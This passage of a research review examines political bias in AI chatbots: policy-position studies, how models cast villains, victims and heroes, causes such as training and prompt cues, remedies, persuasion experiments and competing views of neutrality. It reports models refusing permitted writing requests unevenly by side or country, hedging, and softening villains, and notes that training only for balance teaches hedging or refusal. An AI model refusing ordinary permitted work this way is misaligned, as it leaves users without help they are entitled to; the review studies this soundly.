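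The Oversight Board also asked models for yes-or-no opinions. When models answered, they were less likely to say that users should support restrictive governments than permissive ones. They were also less likely to say there were good reasons to protest against restrictive governments. Of the 232 answers advising against protest in restrictive places, 133 included reasoning that mentioned risk, compared with 18 of 145 for permissive places, so this advice may often reflect the danger from police rather than approval of the government.

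Restrictive governments thus got more protection from attack but less endorsement. Auditors would conclude that the models were unfavourable to these governments if they looked only at opinions, and might conclude the opposite if they looked only at refused flyers. Individual models can also depart from both patterns. For example, all 60 of DeepSeek-V3's opinions about China's authorities were favourable.

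### Left-wing or centrist?

Studies of models' policy positions appear to contradict each other. Some find that nearly every model leans left, while researchers in Sweden found most models near the political centre.

Löhr, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *The Hidden Bias*, gave eight models from 2024 and 2025 the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with an economic and a social axis. The models could only agree or disagree with each statement. For the economic axis, the score is:

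economic score = (net agreement with right-wing statements − net agreement with left-wing statements) ÷ 2

Net agreement is the share of statements a model agreed with minus the share it disagreed with. A score of −1 means the model accepted every left-wing statement and rejected every right-wing one. All eight models scored between −0.57 and −0.92 and were on the libertarian side of the social axis.

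In June 2026, the *Washington Post* asked six chatbots political questions and sorted the arguments in their answers. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, 80 per cent of GPT-5.5's answers contained only left-leaning arguments, compared with 70 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40 per cent for Grok 4.3. The figure for Arya was 50 per cent, even though the right-wing platform Gab markets it as conservative. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only left-leaning arguments in 7 per cent of its answers and both sides in the rest.

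In the Swedish study, *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) gave six models writing tasks. They translated 77 templates from IssueBench into Swedish and combined them with 107 issues, each in IssueBench's three wordings, for a total of 148,302 prompts across the six models. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the position of each text, and the researchers hadn't finished checking its labels against human ones when they published.

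They then compared the texts from neutral prompts with the positions of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties on 97 of the issues, scoring both from −2 (completely against) to +2 (completely in favour). The last four columns show the texts' average distance from a party on the left, the two largest parties of the traditional blocs and a party on the nationalist right.

| Model | Issues with mostly neutral texts | Issues with mostly supportive texts | Left Party | Social Democrats | Moderates | Sweden Democrats |
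|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 31 | 21 | 1.72 | 1.48 | 1.60 | 1.72 |
| DeepSeek | 11 | 38 | 1.72 | 1.45 | 1.60 | 1.75 |
| Gemini | 43 | 27 | 1.73 | 1.49 | 1.58 | 1.71 |
| Mistral | 22 | 31 | 1.71 | 1.45 | 1.59 | 1.74 |
| GPT | 77 | 7 | 1.78 | 1.52 | 1.56 | 1.68 |
| Grok | 9 | 50 | 1.92 | 1.49 | 1.49 | 1.57 |

The centre-left Social Democrats were nearest to all six models, but no model was significantly closer to one party than to another after correction for multiple comparisons. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) quotes Bruinsma as saying that the models "often end up somewhere towards the middle". The exception in the title is Grok, which wrote much more favourably than the others about deporting people for minor offences and requiring health and school staff to report undocumented migrants.

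### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from the tasks they give models. A model that can only agree or disagree can't be neutral, so even a weak but consistent preference produces an extreme score. A model that answers a question can give both sides, and one that writes a report can describe the debate without taking a side. OpenAI's models gave the most one-sided answers in the *Washington Post* test, but a few weeks later they wrote the most neutral texts in the Swedish one. The task may explain much of this difference, but perhaps not all of it, because the questions and possibly the model versions also differed.

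A text's political position also depends on the country. Support for tax-funded healthcare puts a text on the left in the United States but near the middle in Sweden. IssueBench found that every model it compared with American voters was closer to Democrats than to Republicans. Bruinsma and colleagues suggest that political context accounts for part of the contrast, since Sweden generally has higher taxes and more generous welfare.

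Geography alone doesn't explain the different results, though. In neighbouring Denmark, researchers asked models to take positions on statements from candidate tests, which resemble the questionnaires that supplied most of the Swedish issues. They concluded that chatbots are biased and shouldn't give political advice (University of Copenhagen, *Researchers*, 2026). The Swedish team asked for texts instead of positions, which again suggests that the task affects the results.

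The Swedish prompts may also make models look more supportive of proposals than they are. One supposedly neutral prompt asks for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, so a model that follows the instruction will write in favour. No model wrote mostly opposing texts on any of the 107 issues. Apart from Grok, the models leaned on average towards both introducing a third legal gender (+0.83) and repealing the Gender Recognition Act (+0.79). These proposals come from opposite sides of the debate, so the results look more like compliance with the wording than a political view.

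The researchers' distance measure can make neutral texts look centrist. Parties could only score −2, −1, +1 or +2 on an issue. A model that wrote only neutral texts would score zero, which puts it between 1 and 2 points from every party and closest to the party with the fewest scores of −2 or +2. All the distances in the study lie between 1.45 and 1.92, so they are good evidence that no model follows a party's programme, but weak evidence that the models hold centrist views.

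The models also differ from one another. Grok took conservative positions on gender in both the Swedish and the *Washington Post* tests, but it gave more purely left-leaning than purely right-leaning answers across all the *Washington Post* questions. A single label for all AI chatbots would be wrong about Grok on some issues and about Gemini on most.

The Decoder points out that answers sorted into left and right can be one-sided without being biased, because some right-leaning positions in the *Washington Post* test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights. The same would apply to any left-leaning position that conflicts with the evidence.

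### From a position to a cast

A text's political position makes some castings unlikely. For example, a text in favour of taxing the rich will rarely present them as victims. But the position leaves other castings open, as in the rent-cap example. Bruinsma and colleagues point out that texts supporting harsher criminal sentences could emphasise victims, public order, state authority or inequality.

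A text can balance its arguments and still portray one side more sympathetically. A report on a wealth tax could give three arguments on each side and still open with a nurse who can't pay her rent. Gemini's 93 per cent in the *Washington Post* test shows that it usually included both sides' arguments, but not that it gave both sides equally sympathetic characters.

Political stereotypes have even less to do with narrative roles. Löhr and colleagues also had the models take the test as different kinds of people. Gemini 2.0 Flash moved 0.61 points to the right on economics when it answered as a white person, while the two Llama models barely changed for any ethnic group. Giving GPT-4.1-mini the questions in Czech moved it 0.49 points to the right, about twice as far as telling it in English that it was a Czech speaker. These results show which politics a model associates with a group. Such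 associations might affect what a white character believes in a story, but whether that character is the hero or the villain would depend on the plot.

Position studies are still useful for choosing which issues to audit for casting. An issue on which a model almost always takes the same side is a good candidate, and the texts may already exist. For example, the Swedish study includes 462 requests with neutral prompts about harsher penalties for gang crime, 77 for each model. Labelling the villains, victims and heroes in the replies would show whether models that take the same position also blame the same people.

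## Finding the cause of a skew and correcting it

Suppose a swap test shows that a model casts Democrats who block a budget as villains 20 percentage points more often than Republicans who do the same. The model may have learned this skew from its training text, or from later training meant to make it safe and agreeable. The prompt or the user's profile may have introduced it. Or the model may have refused to write the most damning stories about Republicans, leaving only the milder ones to count. An auditor who doesn't know the cause can easily choose a remedy that doesn't address it.

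### Four tests, cheapest first

The first test reuses texts the auditor already has, and the second needs only new prompts. The other two need a base model, the version of a model that has been trained to predict text but hasn't had the later training.

| Possible cause | What to change in the audit | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided refusals | Count only the pairs in which the model wrote both stories | The gap shrinks |
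| Cues in the prompt or about the user | Reword the prompt, change its language, or remove or reverse the user's politics | The gap changes with the cue |
| Later training for safety and tone | Have the base model and the finished model continue the same story openings | Only the finished model has the gap |
| Associations from training text | Make the same comparison | The base model already has the gap |

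A skew can have several causes at once. If the 20-point gap falls to 15 without the refusals and to 12 with neutral wording, and the base model's gap is only 2, later training is probably the largest cause. The split is approximate because causes can overlap. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), for example, Llama 3.1 8B refused the same political questions 1.6 times as often when the simulated user seemed conservative as when the user seemed liberal. Dropping those refusals would also remove part of the effect of the user's apparent politics.

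### Refusals and cues

A model's reluctance can still affect the stories that remain after the auditor drops the refusals. Amayuelas and colleagues found that models refused to argue against a position 2.86 times as often as they refused to argue for it, mostly because of three of the 11 models. When models did argue against a position, they hedged more in every language. Models may therefore soften the stories they complete, so the auditor should also compare how directly the two versions state who caused the harm.

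The auditor can also vary the features of a request that might be causing refusals. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) describes experiments on ten models. The Chinese-developed ones were much more likely to refuse a request about China than the same request about a foreign or fictional country. But refusals depended more on whether the request could bring people together than on whether it favoured the government, even for peaceful pro-government rallies. An auditor who tested only protest flyers might have attributed the refusals to criticism of the government.

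Nguyen and colleagues tested for sycophancy by changing the nationality in the prompt, and an auditor can do the same with the user's politics. *Us-vs-Them bias in Large Language Models* (Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2025) shows how strong a political cue can be. In the study, five models completed sentences beginning "We are" and "They are", first without a persona and then as a conservative or a liberal. GPT-4.1 scored the sentences from 0 to 100 for solidarity with the in-group ("we") or hostility to the out-group ("they").

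GPT-4.1's hostility score was 45 without a persona, 69 with a liberal persona and 87 with a conservative one. All five models produced more hostile text with conservative personas than with liberal ones. The text from liberal personas generally expressed at least as much solidarity. Asking for sentences about the opposing party raised hostility by a further 8 to 9 per cent on average.

Hostility is close to villain casting, but a hostile sentence may not blame anyone for a harm. The scores without a persona are also a poor baseline, because many of those sentences probably weren't about rival groups. The words most closely associated with "they" in them included "lovely", "gorgeous" and "dancing". Part of the jump may come from the change of subject.

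### Training text or later training?

Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so an auditor comparing one with its instruction-tuned version has to give both a text to continue, such as "The inspections stopped in 2023 because", rather than ask for a newspaper column. Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, instead put people's survey answers in the prompt as examples. They found that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions, can change the direction of its political bias.

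Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared the base and finished versions of seven small models, four Chinese and three Western. The models read about conflicts between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and chose which had acted more justifiably. A second question asked which had acted less justifiably. Bladon and Bent averaged over both orders of the country names and calculated each model's preference for China:

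preference = log P(China) − log P(other country)

On a scale where zero means no preference, the base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15 and the finished version scored +2.91, which is odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. In six of the seven model families, later training moved the model in the direction associated with its developer's home region, though chance could explain this result. Qwen was the only Chinese model that ended up clearly favouring China.

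This is good evidence that later training can produce a measurable preference, but it is weaker evidence about stories. When Qwen's finished version could explain its reasoning before choosing, its score fell to 0.84, and its actual choices split almost evenly between China and the other countries.

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) found a different pattern for political positions. The training data of the open models it studied leaned left, and the models' stances correlated strongly with those in the data. Most base models already showed this correlation, and it persisted through later training. The correlation doesn't prove that the data caused the stances. Even if it did, the two studies needn't conflict, because a model could pick up a position on taxes from its pre-training text and a preference between countries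 in later training. An auditor therefore has to test the particular skew they found.

A gap in a base model can also come from training text that other models filtered or wrote. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) notes that Qwen's developers used earlier finished models to filter Qwen 2.5's training text and write some of it. The paper also examines OLMo-2, whose developers released a version after each stage of training. An auditor could run the same story openings on every version to find the stage where a gap appears. Outside auditors can't do this for ChatGPT or Claude because the base models aren't public, so they can test only for refusals and cues.

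### Do models avoid writing villains?

Safety training might make models worse at portraying villains. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had leading models of the time play 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. A language model deducted points wherever a performance didn't fit the character. Average scores were 3.21 for moral paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Most of the drop came between flawed but good characters and egoists. In one scene between two scheming rulers, Claude Opus 4.1 replaced the scheming with insults and physical threats.

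Yi and colleagues attribute the decline to safety training, but they compared only finished models, so they can't separate its effect from other causes. Villains made up just 2.6 per cent of the characters in their full collection, and models may have had fewer examples to learn from. Villains described as loyal also lost more points on average (3.74) than those described as cruel (3.33), which fits the safety training explanation poorly, though only 23 villains were described as loyal.

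The study measures acting, so it is only an inference that a model reluctant to write villains would shift blame onto an impersonal force, such as the weather, or a target few readers would defend, such as a greedy property developer. Rettberg and Wigers (2025) provide the closest evidence in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*. They generated 50 stories for each of 236 countries with gpt-4o-mini and read a selection closely. The threats included droughts, extreme weather and developers. In the Israeli stories, the opponents were vague, such as masked individuals attacking a peace artwork, or developers who wanted to replace an olive grove with hotels. But in one Palestinian story the opponent was clearly the Israeli army, so the model didn't avoid political villains altogether.

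Rettberg and Wigers suggest that filtered training data or later training made the stories bland, but they didn't test either explanation. The plots also resemble Hallmark's small-town television films, so the property developers in them may be a convention of the genre. An auditor could test whether safety training shifts blame away from political parties by having base and finished models continue the same openings, then sorting the villains into parties, individuals, companies and impersonal forces. If it does, parties should make up a smaller share of the finished model's villains, and another category should make up a larger one.

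Even when a model often avoids a choice, the choices it does make can still be skewed. Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, had six models continue a story about a talking animal whose gender the prompt didn't reveal. Of the 23,800 stories, 57.2 per cent used neutral pronouns or none, 40.6 per cent used masculine pronouns and 2.2 per cent used feminine ones. About 1,300 people had continued a nearly identical story set at a river, so the fairest comparison with people uses only the models' river stories.

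| River stories | Neutral or no pronoun | Masculine | Feminine |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% |
| Models | 65.6% | 31.6% | 2.8% |

The models wrote about a fifth fewer masculine animals than people did, but about four-fifths fewer feminine ones. Finkley and colleagues speculate that developers encourage neutrality to counter gender bias, and argue that neutrality can make the imbalance worse. But OLMo3, which avoided gender most often (in 85 per cent of its stories), made 22 per cent of its gendered animals female, close to the 25 per cent in people's stories. GPT-5.1 avoided gender least, and only 3 per cent of its gendered animals were female.

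Neutrality can therefore hide an imbalance without being its cause. The study is about gender, not narrative roles, but the same could happen with villains. If a model names no villain in 80 per cent of its stories, the auditor still needs to check who the villains are in the other 20 per cent.

### Comparing remedies

When a cue in the prompt causes a skew, a better prompt may be enough to correct it. A skew from training is harder to remove because it can appear under many different wordings of the prompt. The table shows how far instructions and further training have reduced related biases, though none of these reductions was measured by counting villains.

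| Study | Remedy and model | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bladon and Bent | Instruction to be neutral, Qwen 2.5 | Reluctance to blame China (log-odds) | 3.11 | 1.99 |
| Phan and colleagues | Even-handedness instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 | Balanced rhetoric | 39.3% | 50.8% |
| | | Helpfulness | 64.3% | 52.4% |
| Prama and colleagues | Three examples in the prompt, LLaMA-7B | Hostility to "they" (0–100) | 75.4 | 59.9 |
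| | Further training, LLaMA-7B | Hostility to "they" (0–100) | 75.4 | 18.4 |
| Phan and colleagues | Further training, Qwen3-14B | Balanced rhetoric | 20.9% | 61.5% |
| | | Helpfulness | 51.6% | 95.1% |

General instructions help only partly. Bladon and Bent's instruction reduced Qwen's preference by 56 per cent when it was asked who had acted more justifiably, but by only 36 per cent when it was asked who had acted less justifiably, a question closer to choosing a villain. Phan and colleagues tested the instructions Anthropic uses on its Claude website, which made Claude's answers more balanced but less helpful by about the same amount.

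None of these three studies tested the more specific instruction to state who disputes the blame. It would have helped with the Port Ansel news report, in which nobody from Harbour answers the accusation about the unsafe flats. But a model might invent a denial or cast doubt on the guilt of a clear culprit, so the instruction should ask for a dispute only if the prompt or a cited source contains one.

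The three studies didn't test asking for several versions of the same story either. Repeating the request may not change much, since most of the American stories that Rettberg and Wigers collected had the same plot. Asking for one version from each party's point of view seems more promising, because the villain at least has to change. But the user then has to read both versions, and one may be much more persuasive than the other.

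Another option is to list the roles in a draft and have the model revise it if the casting looks uneven. Direct evidence is missing here too, but *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) tested a different kind of editing, in which Gemini removed clichés and overwritten prose from 278 of its own stories. A classifier that used only narrative features, such as plot and character, could still tell AI stories from human ones almost as well as before (F1 fell from 0.955 to 0.939). This suggests that polishing the prose of a long story leaves its structure alone, so a role edit may have to change the plot. In a text as short as the Harrow Court report, changing the order and a few words is enough to switch the villain.

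Further training has the strongest evidence. Phan and colleagues used about 1,000 prompts, half to train balance and half to train helpfulness. For the balance prompts, they multiplied the two scores:

reward = balance score × helpfulness score

An unhelpful answer gets no reward under this formula, however balanced it is. Phan and colleagues warn that a model trained only for balance would learn to hedge or refuse. Their model also improved on a separate test with different prompts, treating 98 per cent of opposing requests alike, up from 82 per cent. Its policy preferences also moved towards the centre, although the training didn't target them.

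Prama and colleagues' training reduced hostility far more than examples in the prompt did, but GPT-4.1 both wrote the balanced judgements used in training and scored the results. After training, words typical of the "We are" sentences included "family-owned", "services" and "announce". Some of the apparent improvement may therefore come from sentences becoming company announcements, which have little to do with rival groups.

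### How a remedy can fail

In this invented example, a developer tries three corrections on a model that blames Harbour more often than Hill. Each row covers 200 columns, and each party runs the council in half of them.

| Version and issue | Harbour is the villain | Hill is the villain | Migrants are the villain | No villain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction, housing | 100 | 60 | 10 | 30 |
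| Correction A, housing | 4 | 4 | 2 | 190 |
| Correction B, housing | 40 | 40 | 90 | 30 |
| Correction C, housing | 80 | 80 | 10 | 30 |
| Correction C, policing | 105 | 55 | 10 | 30 |

All three corrections close the gap between the parties on housing, so an audit that reported only this gap would pass them all. Correction A removes nearly every villain, and correction B casts migrants as the villains instead. Correction C appears to work on housing but fails on policing, an issue that the developer didn't use in the correction.

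A repeat audit should therefore cover several unseen issues and record every villain, including groups that weren't in the original comparison. If migrants also become the villains in columns about bus fares and flood defences, the correction has created a new skew beyond housing. The auditor should also include prompts in which the facts establish who the villain is, like the attack on the border post. A model that no longer names the soldiers who shot the guards has become less accurate, even if it treats both countries alike.

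The auditor should choose the test issues before the developer starts the correction and keep them secret. If the developer sees the results and adjusts the correction, the next audit needs new issues, because the old ones no longer show how the model handles a dispute it wasn't corrected on. The labeller should also be a different model from the one that guided the training. Phan and colleagues, for example, used Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge in training and GPT-5.5 to evaluate the results.

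## What skewed casting means for readers and for political neutrality

Correcting a skew takes time and can create a new one, so developers have to decide which skews are worth correcting. That depends on whether casting changes what readers think and on what a politically neutral model would do. Experiments have begun to answer the first question, but the second is partly a matter of values, and people who have thought hard about it give incompatible answers.

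### Do heroes, villains and victims change minds?

*Characters matter* (2019), by Shanahan and other colleagues, is one of the more direct NPF experiments on roles. The researchers played eight messages about flood risk to 90 people in flood-prone parts of Montana, who turned a dial to show how they felt from second to second. Two messages presented the science plainly, and six put it into stories about heroes, victims, or victims who become heroes. Listeners reacted positively to both kinds of hero and slightly negatively to characters who remained victims. But the study measured feelings during a message rather than opinions afterwards, and it didn't test villains.

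Opinions seem harder to move. In November 2020, Peterson, Zanocco and Smith-Walter tested one-sentence stories about COVID-19 on 1,000 Americans (*Lost in Translation*, 2022). About a third read a "story of fear", in which the pandemic was a major problem that had hurt many people. Another third read a "story of hope", in which officials, medical professionals and community members would work together to strengthen the economy and public health. The rest read neither. Everyone then rated the importance of the official social-distancing guidelines from 1 to 7. In NPF terms, the story of fear has victims and the story of hope has heroes, but neither blames a person or group.

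Neither story made a detectable difference. Compared with the control group, ratings were 0.14 points higher after the story of fear and 0.01 points higher after the story of hope. The published p-values imply 95% intervals of about −0.1 to 0.4 and −0.3 to 0.3, respectively. Democrats, by comparison, rated the guidelines about 1.1 points higher than Republicans did. The results for the two stories are good evidence against a large effect, but a small one could easily have gone undetected.

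There were also reasons to expect the ratings to change little. The average was already 5.77 out of 7, after months of partisan argument about the pandemic, and Peterson and colleagues acknowledge that one sentence may be too short to absorb a reader. They compared kinds of story, not characters, so their result is weak evidence about villains. But they point out that few NPF experiments have found that reading a narrative changes opinions, and suggest that stories may mostly influence people who already agree or disagree with the story.

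Jones and colleagues describe an experiment by Lybecker, McBeth and Sargent that used opposing stories about climate change, with narrators designed to appeal to particular groups. How persuasive people found a story depended substantially on who told it and how well that narrator fitted their existing outlook. Because a chatbot has no obvious party or home town, some readers may accept its villains more readily than a campaigner's, though the experiment didn't test this.

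### Persuasion by AI

AI-written messages can change political attitudes. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 4,829 participants on policies such as a carbon tax and a ban on assault weapons. The models' messages moved readers about as much as messages by ordinary people. They tended to be more persuasive when readers saw the author as factual, logical and dispassionate, which hints that heroes and villains weren't the main source of the persuasion.

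Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, randomly assigned American voters to discuss a policy issue with a language model. On average, voters moved 3.5 percentage points towards the model's position, at least as much as professional campaign advertising typically achieves. That average includes conversations in which the researchers had told the model to argue for one side, and these shifted attitudes by over 10 points more than ordinary conversations did. Ordinary conversations had no detectable effect, and the interval around the estimate excluded even the smallest effect that the researchers had said in advance would matter.

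Voters who followed the news or were interested in politics were no harder to persuade than other voters, although people changed their views less when the model argued against their own party. An auditor therefore can't assume that a slanted story won't persuade well-informed readers.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of casting in AI-written text. Bai and colleagues compared persuasive messages with neutral ones, and Aldahoul and colleagues varied which side a model argued for, so the arguments changed along with any heroes and villains. A clean test would keep the facts and the policy position the same and change only the roles, as in the two Harrow Court paragraphs. Half the readers would see each version, and all of them would then say how much they blamed the landlord, how much they sympathized with the tenants, and whether they supported a rent cap.

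If answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 30, such a test would need about 1,150 readers per version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 3.5 points. Blame is probably easier to shift than support for a policy, so an experiment that asked only about support for rent caps could miss the main effect.

Until an experiment tests this directly, the best guess is that a mild skew in one ordinary answer rarely changes anyone's policy views. Text written to persuade is a greater concern, because a campaigner can ask a model for a speech with a particular villain and send it to thousands of people who never see the prompt. Existing experiments also provide little evidence about how people are affected by seeing the same villain in hundreds of AI-written summaries over several years.

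### Four views of neutrality

People could object to skewed casting as unfair even if it changed nobody's vote. A party's supporters, for example, could complain that a chatbot keeps making their party the villain. Whether the complaint is justified depends on what neutrality requires.

Anthropic says it trains Claude to approach different political viewpoints with "equal depth, engagement, and analytical rigor" (*An update on our election safeguards*, 2026). The case for this is that a chatbot serves people of every party, and nobody elected its developer to decide which of them is right. An auditor can also check for equal treatment without first settling the political dispute.

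Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, applies a similar idea to readers instead of texts. On a controversial topic, as many people as possible on each side should say that an answer fairly includes their perspective, and the same percentage of each side should approve. A report that 60 per cent of both Harbour and Hill supporters call fair would meet the second condition, but one that 90 per cent of Harbour supporters and 50 per cent of Hill supporters call fair wouldn't, even if more people approved of it overall. Stray argues that accuracy isn't enough because true statements can also deceive, as the Harrow Court paragraphs illustrate. He also rejects the idea that AI should leave people's beliefs unchanged, since a machine with that goal would lie to stop them from changing their minds.

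**Casting should follow the evidence, even when that means blaming one side.** The NPF's founders take a similar position. In *Innovations and Future Directions for the Narrative Policy Framework*, Shanahan, McBeth and Jones (2022) restate two premises from their earlier work, that science and evidence come before falsehoods and that democratic institutions matter. They regard relativism as a threat to both. They had researchers in mind, not chatbots, but the premise about evidence applies readily to casting. If an inquiry has established who cancelled a building's safety inspections, a report that spreads the blame misleads its readers and wrongs the people who lost their homes.

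Evidence more often shows who did something than who deserves blame for it. An inquiry might prove that a council cancelled inspections but leave open whether it had the money to pay for them. When the facts don't settle who is the victim or villain and the writer has to choose, this view gives much less guidance.

**One approach to neutrality takes account of unequal power and past harm.** The philosopher Iris Marion Young argued in *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990) that the ideal of impartiality lets dominant groups present their own perspective as universal. On this view, a model that gives landlords and tenants equal sympathy isn't neutral, because landlords can already afford lawyers and press officers. A villain role may also do far more damage to a small minority with a history of persecution than to a governing party. Stanford's business school makes a narrower point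 in an article about research by the political economist Andy Hall, which is that a model that retreats to a neutral stance could inadvertently reinforce the status quo, and that this is also a slant. Hall says there is "no clean solution".

People often disagree about who has the power, though. A rural conservative and an urban liberal may each believe that the other side runs the country, and a model can't favour the weaker side without first deciding which one that is. Always making a group the victim to compensate for past harm could also hurt that group, because readers don't necessarily think well of victims. The 2023 stories in which Maria kept struggling at school, for example, did not flatter her.

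**Full neutrality is impossible, so the goal should be to approximate it.** Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* argues that what seems neutral to one person can seem biased to another, and that a moderate opinion is itself a political position. If so, a model isn't neutral just because it stays near the middle of Swedish politics, as Chalmers University of Technology reported of most models, or includes both sides' arguments, as Gemini usually did in the *Washington Post* test. Aldahoul and colleagues avoid the term "political bias" because it implies a departure from neutrality, which nobody has defined well.

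Fisher and colleagues (2025) agree that neutrality is impossible but argue that developers can still approximate it. Casting supports the claim that neutrality is impossible, since any account of Harrow Court has to open with something, and both obvious openings favour a side. A developer could publish the standard it uses, or have the model offer a second version from the other party's point of view. Another possibility, raised by Stanford GSB, is to have separate models with different politics. Hall likes this idea because no single company would then seem to dictate values to everyone.

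But a developer can only approximate neutrality if it has a target. Without one, it could excuse almost any skew by saying that perfect neutrality is impossible. This view therefore works best when combined with one of the others and a stated limit on the acceptable gap.

### One result, four verdicts

Suppose an inquiry finds that Port Ansel's council, then run by the Harbour Party, cancelled the inspections at the Quay Street flats. An auditor puts the findings in a prompt and asks a model for 100 news reports, then asks for another 100 with the Harbour and Hill parties swapped. The model casts Harbour as the villain in 90 of the first 100 reports and Hill as the villain in 70 of the second. Most of the flats' 340 residents are recent migrants with little money, and nearly every report mentions them only as a number.

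The developer can correct the gap by bringing both rates to 80 or by raising Hill's rate to 90.

| View | Harbour 90, Hill 70 | Both 80 | Both 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the sides alike | Skewed against Harbour | Even | Even |
| Follow the evidence | Too lenient, mostly on Hill | Too lenient on both | Best of the three |
| Attend to unequal power | Neglects the residents | Neglects the residents | Neglects the residents |
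| Approximate neutrality | Depends on the stated limit | Acceptable | Acceptable |

A developer who only wants equal treatment has no reason to prefer that the model name an established culprit in 90 percent of its reports rather than 80 percent. A developer who wants the reports to follow the evidence would prefer 90 percent, because the model would then leave the culprit out less often. The two would recommend different corrections, though both agree that the original casting is faulty.

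Neither correction would satisfy someone concerned about power, who would probably care more about the 340 people who lost their homes than about which party gets the blame. They would want more reports that open with a named resident, like the one about Rosa Lind on her bench. An audit that counted only party villains would not show the need for such reports.

Without the inquiry, the evidence might no longer favour either party, but someone who wants the sides treated alike would consider the 20-point gap just as bad.

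### Does even casting create false balance?

The main objection to balanced casting is that the sides in a dispute are often not equally to blame, so a model that balances them will mislead people. Newspaper coverage of global warming is a well-known precedent. Boykoff and Boykoff's *Balance as Bias* (2004) examined 636 articles on the subject that four leading American newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. About 53 per cent gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to the warming and the view that natural fluctuations alone explained it. Each article may have looked fair, but together they made the science seem far less settled than it was.

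Balanced casting could do the same with blame. A model that had to cast oil companies and climate scientists as villains equally often would soon have to invent misconduct by scientists, because there are too few real cases. Training could make this worse if developers reward balanced scores, because the model will learn to produce them whether or not the facts support them.

This is a strong objection to equal shares, but it doesn't work against a swap test, which only requires the model to treat the same conduct alike. A model can pass the test and still blame one country far more often in stories about real events, because that country has attacked more often.

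The reply is less convincing for roles the writer chooses. Climate scientists and oil companies can't simply swap roles, so somebody has to judge how much blame each deserves, and a developer can get that wrong. Treating an open question as settled is as much of an error as the reverse, and it may be harder to notice when everyone at the company agrees.

Equal approval is more prone to false balance than equal treatment is. Suppose 80 per cent of Hill supporters but only 30 per cent of Harbour supporters think it fair for a report to blame Harbour for the inspections, while 50 per cent of each side think a vaguer report that names nobody is fair. The vague report is better by Stray's second condition, even though the inquiry has established who was responsible. Stray could answer that his definition covers only controversial topics and that the inquiry has settled this one, but the developer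 would then have to overrule Harbour's supporters, who disagree.

Hall expects a similar problem with readers. He and his co-authors plan to study issues on which the facts are clear, and he thinks people may see bias even in a plain statement of those facts. If he is right, a model that avoids false balance will sometimes seem biased to people whose side the facts reflect badly on. A writer can reduce this impression without obscuring who is responsible, for example by naming Harbour as responsible and then reporting its explanation in full.

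### What Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests would miss

OpenAI published a test of political bias in its own models in October 2025, and Anthropic did the same in November. Both tests apply some of these ideas, but neither has a separate score for who is cast as the villain, victim or hero.

Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* gives a model two prompts that ask for opposing positions on the same issue, such as a funny story for a policy and one against it. A Claude model then judges whether one response is better or the two are similarly helpful. It compares arguments on evidence and persuasiveness, and creative writing on originality, execution and how engaging the text is. The final score is the percentage of pairs the grader judges similarly helpful. Refusals and acknowledgement of opposing views have separate scores.

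OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, ranging from charged liberal to neutral to charged conservative. GPT-5 grades each answer from 0 to 1, where 0 is unbiased.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics | About 500 questions on 100 topics |
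| Comparison | Two opposing responses with each other | Each response with written criteria |
| What counts as bias | Giving one side a better response | Dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, stating opinions as its own, one-sided coverage, unjustified refusals |
| Closest to casting | Persuasiveness and engagement | Amplified slant and one-sided coverage |

Anthropic's test could easily pass a pair of stories with skewed casting. Suppose a model writes two equally funny stories about rent caps. The villain is a clumsy computer program that sets rents in the story supporting caps, and a tenant who cheats her elderly landlord in the story opposing them. Both stories are original, well written and engaging, but only the second makes a member of the opposing side look dishonest. The grader might notice that the second story is more persuasive, but persuasiveness isn't among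 the criteria for creative writing.

The prompts also ask for a side, so the results don't show whom a model would blame in an ordinary news report.

The top scores on this test leave little room for improvement. Fortune (2025) reported 94 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 97 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported 98.3 per cent for Mythos 5.1, up from 94.9 for Mythos 5, or about 23 uneven pairs instead of 69. Part of the gain came from more even treatment of requests for humorous political stories, where casting matters most, but the card doesn't report who the villains were.

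The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) reports that three newer Claude models scored 99 per cent for even-handedness in October. The machine-run site also tested two of them on its own 36 pairs of mirrored prompts, and a judge from another developer rated 34 to 36 of the pairs even-handed. With so few pairs, even a perfect result is compatible with a true rate of about 90 per cent.

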